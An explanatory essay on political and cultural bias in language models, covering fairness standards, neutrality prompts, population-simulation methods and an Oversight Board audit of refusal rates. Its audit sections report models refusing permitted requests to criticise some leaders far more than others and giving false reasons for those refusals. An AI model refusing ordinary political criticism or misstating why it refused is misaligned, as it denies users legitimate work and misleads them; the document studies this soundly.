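A model can seem neutral and still leave out most of the range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that scored higher for covering many viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral, though the correlation was moderate. A cautious answer from the middle of the debate may offend few people but omit the views on either side.

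### Three requests that pull the standards apart

Western Sahara is a fairly easy case for accuracy and range. Morocco controls most of the territory, the Polisario Front wants independence, and the United Nations lists the territory as one that doesn't yet govern itself. A model can state these facts and then give each side's reasons. Distribution is much harder to apply, because it requires choosing a population. Most people on Earth have never thought about the territory, while most Moroccans presumably consider it Moroccan and most people in the Sahrawi refugee camps presumably don't.

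For an atrocity such as Srebrenica, matching the distribution of opinion can conflict with accuracy. Serbia's government condemns the killings but rejects the international courts' ruling of genocide. Suppose 70% of some population also rejects the ruling (an invented figure). A model that matched this distribution would tell seven in ten users that no genocide took place. It could avoid this by reporting that 70% of people there reject the ruling, which would be a true statement about opinion.

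Giving the rulings and the denial equal space would wrongly suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced. The range standard excludes the denial only if someone has decided that the evidence settles the matter, so this standard depends on accuracy. A student of Serbian politics may still have good reason to ask for the government's argument. The model can give it if the answer makes clear whose argument it is and what the courts found.

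A request for a short story about a woman in Guatemala City raises different problems, because fiction can invent facts and one story can't include every kind of Guatemalan life. Matching the distribution of real lives makes sense only across many stories, and even then it may be the wrong goal, since detective novels contain far more murders than any real city. A more modest requirement is that the character's nationality shouldn't determine her role unless the user asks for that. A model fails this requirement if it responds to otherwise identical requests by making Guatemalan women patients and Swedish women doctors.

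Developers can overcorrect for this kind of skew. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people after it had drawn Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. Variety is a sensible default for "a nurse", because the request leaves the person's appearance open, but a picture of a particular army in a particular year can be false. Similarly, a model that always added an ethnic minority character to its written stories about an Icelandic village in 1750 would replace one inaccurate picture with another.

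No single standard suits all three requests. The most workable approach is probably to choose the standard that fits the request, as long as the answer stays accurate. A model would give the range of views when asked about a contested claim, and describe how views are distributed among Moroccans when asked "What do Moroccans think?" It would present a named perspective when the user asks for one.

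### Telling a model to be neutral, or to take a side

Salnikov and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, adding a sentence to their questions about disputed history that told models to be unbiased and to avoid stereotypes. With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one in 83.3% of answers, up from 81.0%, a difference of one answer in 42. GigaChat-Max chose the American account slightly less often (66.7%, down from 71.4%), and Llama 4 Maverick called the accounts equally correct more often (52.4%, up from 42.9%).

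Other neutrality prompts have reduced bias more. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper roughly halved its bias score on disputed territories, and an instruction to be neutral more than halved Qwen's preference for China in one of Bladon and Bent's tests. But none of these prompts removed the bias entirely, and a user cannot tell from a single answer whether the instruction worked.

Models are much more reliable at following instructions to take a side. When Salnikov and colleagues told the four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the share of answers that chose the Chinese account rose from between 14.3% and 23.8% to between 92.9% and 100%. This meets the perspective standard, since the user asked for a patriot's view, but it would be a mistake to treat the answers as representative of Chinese opinion, which is surely less uniform. Prompts that name only a nationality can also produce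 stereotypes, as with the simulated Russian who condemned sex outside marriage.

### Simulating many people instead of one

If one simulated citizen is a caricature, a model might do better by simulating a whole population. Wu and colleagues developed a method that does this without survey answers:

1. The method always uses age and gender, and a model chooses whether education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question.
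2. The researchers combine these into groups, using public statistics on the country's population.
3. A model writes several different viewpoints for each group.
4. A model estimates how someone with each viewpoint would answer, and the researchers average the estimates.

They compared the results with real answers to 2,088 survey questions, covering 131 countries in all. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and real distributions, where 0 means they are identical. The "community models" are an earlier method that averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities.

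| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's name only | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Country's name, plus an instruction to consider several viewpoints | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Community models | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Several viewpoints for each group | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

Simulating groups cut the distance by 11% to 36% compared with giving only the country's name. Compared with the community models, it cut the distance by 12.8% to 24.5% on all the questions and by 8.4% to 26.4% on a subset about health and the environment. Just telling the models to consider several viewpoints made three of the four worse.

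The simulated groups may not be much like the real ones, though. In a faithful simulation, a group that makes up 30% of a country should count for more than one that makes up 2%. Yet Wu and colleagues got slightly better results when they gave every group equal weight, partly because their predictions for larger groups had larger errors. Some of the improvement may come from averaging itself. At the temperature of 0.1 that the researchers used, each answer is very lopsided. Averaging many of them usually gives a more even result, which is closer to a divided population even if the simulated viewpoints are wrong.

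Training a model on real survey answers is an unreliable alternative. On questions not included in the training, it cut Mistral's distance to 0.217, below the 0.292 for simulated viewpoints. But Qwen2.5's distance rose to 0.539, worse than the 0.394 for the country's name alone.

Abels and colleagues put real respondents' values into the prompt instead of training the models further. These value personas made predictions more accurate for most combinations of 12 models and ten countries, and a few personas were enough to achieve much of the gain. Once a persona described someone's values, adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference.

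The personas' answers still varied less than real people's. Raising the temperature spreads answers out, but it also tends to pull their average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives options 1 to 5 on a five-point scale probabilities of 0.1%, 0.9%, 9%, 80% and 10%. The average answer is 3.99. At a temperature of 3, it falls to 3.67, so the simulated country seems to agree less.

To prevent this, Abels and colleagues made each option's new probability proportional to

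*p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*),

where *p* is the original probability, *T* is the temperature and *r* is the option's number. They choose *β* so that the average stays the same. In the example, the average returns to 3.99, with 45% on option 4, 31% on option 5 and 16% on option 3. They set the temperature by comparing the model's answers with real ones on other questions, then tested it on a question they had left out. The corrected distributions were much closer to people's.

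This method is limited by the surveys behind it. It can't help with a country that no survey has covered, and an old survey would give the model old opinions. The method predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether value personas would improve an ordinary description of Ghana.

### Asking for percentages and adding text

A user who wants to know how divided a country is can ask the model for percentages. In the comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, the percentages models gave matched the spread of real people's answers much more closely than the models' own choices did, though they were slightly too even. Asking for percentages takes no extra work and suits the distribution standard well. But percentages with the right spread can still show the wrong opinion as the most common, and a reader may take "62%" for a survey result when it is only the model's guess.

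There is only indirect evidence that adding text from under-represented countries would work, though it sounds like the most thorough remedy. Waight and colleagues changed what a small model wrote about China by adding scripted articles, but this introduced a new skew. Yahia and colleagues found that mixing text collections can also strengthen stereotypes. Training a model on more Guatemalan newspapers would probably teach it more facts about Guatemala, but its stories might not contain fewer Guatemalan patients, and post-training could narrow the output again.

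### When a model declines to criticise

A model can also give a skewed account by refusing some requests. Suppose 100 people ask for a satirical poem about one leader and 100 ask for one about another. If the model refuses 14% of the first requests and 34% of the second, it produces 86 poems about the first leader and 66 about the second. Every poem might be fair, but anyone who read all of them would see less mockery of the second leader.

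Those percentages come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Its questions covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

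For each place, the Board named four targets: a leader, an office such as "the King", an institution and the government in general. For each target, it requested a protest flyer and a critical limerick, asked three yes-or-no questions about whether the target deserved support or protest, and made two requests that involved violence. It repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 usable answers. It sent all the prompts in English from an Australian internet address, using the companies' developer interfaces rather than their chat apps.

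Models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. This estimate is imprecise (range 2.75 to 27.1) because there were only ten places.

It is only partly right to summarise this result as "Western leaders are easier to criticise than authoritarian ones", because the permissive group includes Chile, Japan and Taiwan, and models treated some leaders in ways that fit neither description. The table shows how many of five requested flyers three of the models each produced.

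| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
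| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini and Llama criticised Erdoğan as readily as Trump, although Turkey enforces laws against insulting its president. Claude treated the elected president of Taiwan much as it treated Erdoğan. On average, the ten models refused about 24% of flyer and limerick requests for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive places.

Several rows in the Board's breakdown of the Taiwan results by model seem to carry the wrong names. For example, Gemini 3 Flash is listed with a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan, but according to the text, this model refused no flyers or limericks. The figures match the text if they are assigned to the models in alphabetical order. In that case, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3, which refused only 2.6% of requests about the other four permissive places. The averages are the same either way.

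Models also gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman on the grounds that it couldn't criticise "any other specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy to a user in Australia, where those laws don't apply.

### Is the silence censorship or caution?

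Some of the refusals may have a more innocent explanation. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the place. When that place was Thailand, a model could reasonably infer that the user or the people handing out the flyers were there and could go to prison. The Board illustrates the harm with a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts didn't mention Brisbane. Limericks carry less of this risk, and most models did refuse them less often than flyers.

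The yes-or-no questions also suggest that models confuse whether a protest is dangerous with whether it is justified. Models refused 41% of these questions for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to support permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk" in their explanations, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. A fair answer would discuss the risks of protesting separately from the reasons for it.

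Caution doesn't explain every result. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions all 60 times it answered, and DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to them 84% of the time, but R1 was favourable to Turkey's only 2% of the time. That looks like a preference for China's government rather than for strict governments in general. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an earlier audit of four models, also found that DeepSeek favours China but rates some Western leaders highly too.

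The Board doesn't know what caused the refusals. A Board member suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* (Suzor) that poor checking by developers could account for many of them, without deliberate censorship. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or limericks for either group, so the difference is avoidable. Whether a developer should avoid it is harder to decide for the flyers than for the limericks, because the flyers could put users in danger.

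Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and got no immediate reply.

### What developers promise

Developers' stated aims lean towards different standards of fairness. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its models often answered the Board's opinion questions with facts or several perspectives instead of taking a position, which is close to the range standard. OpenAI uses the phrase "objective by default" for ChatGPT, which sounds more like the accuracy standard. xAI aims to "maximize" users' control, and Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give an opinion. Google had announced no comparable effort for Gemini when the Board published its study, though Gemini 3 Flash usually declined to give opinions.

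These aims are general enough to cover any country, but the tests behind them mostly concern the United States. In April 2026, Anthropic reported political neutrality scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in an update on its preparations for the American midterm elections, according to AI Productivity. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that its even-handedness test focused on American politics and didn't assess other countries. OpenAI started its 2025 evaluation of political bias with conversations in US English, and reported that early results elsewhere showed similar kinds of bias. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still be biased about another country's politics, for example by refusing to criticise the king of Thailand.

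The rules on local law leave a similar gap. All six companies in the Board's study tell users not to break local laws. That is clear enough for someone in Bangkok, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when someone in Australia asks for a poem about Thailand's king. The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a law or government request has affected an answer and which country it came from.

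In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Such a policy might not cover the pattern that the Board found, because refusing to write a limerick doesn't distort the answer to a factual question.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School whom Tang quotes, recommends that developers audit their models in several languages and stop treating thousands of copies of one state's account as independent sources. The Board's prompts would be a good start. Developers could translate them, add many more countries, and state in each prompt where the protest is. If a model still refused to help a demonstrator in Brisbane criticise Xi Jinping but helped the same person criticise Trump, danger to the user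 would be a much weaker excuse for the refusal.
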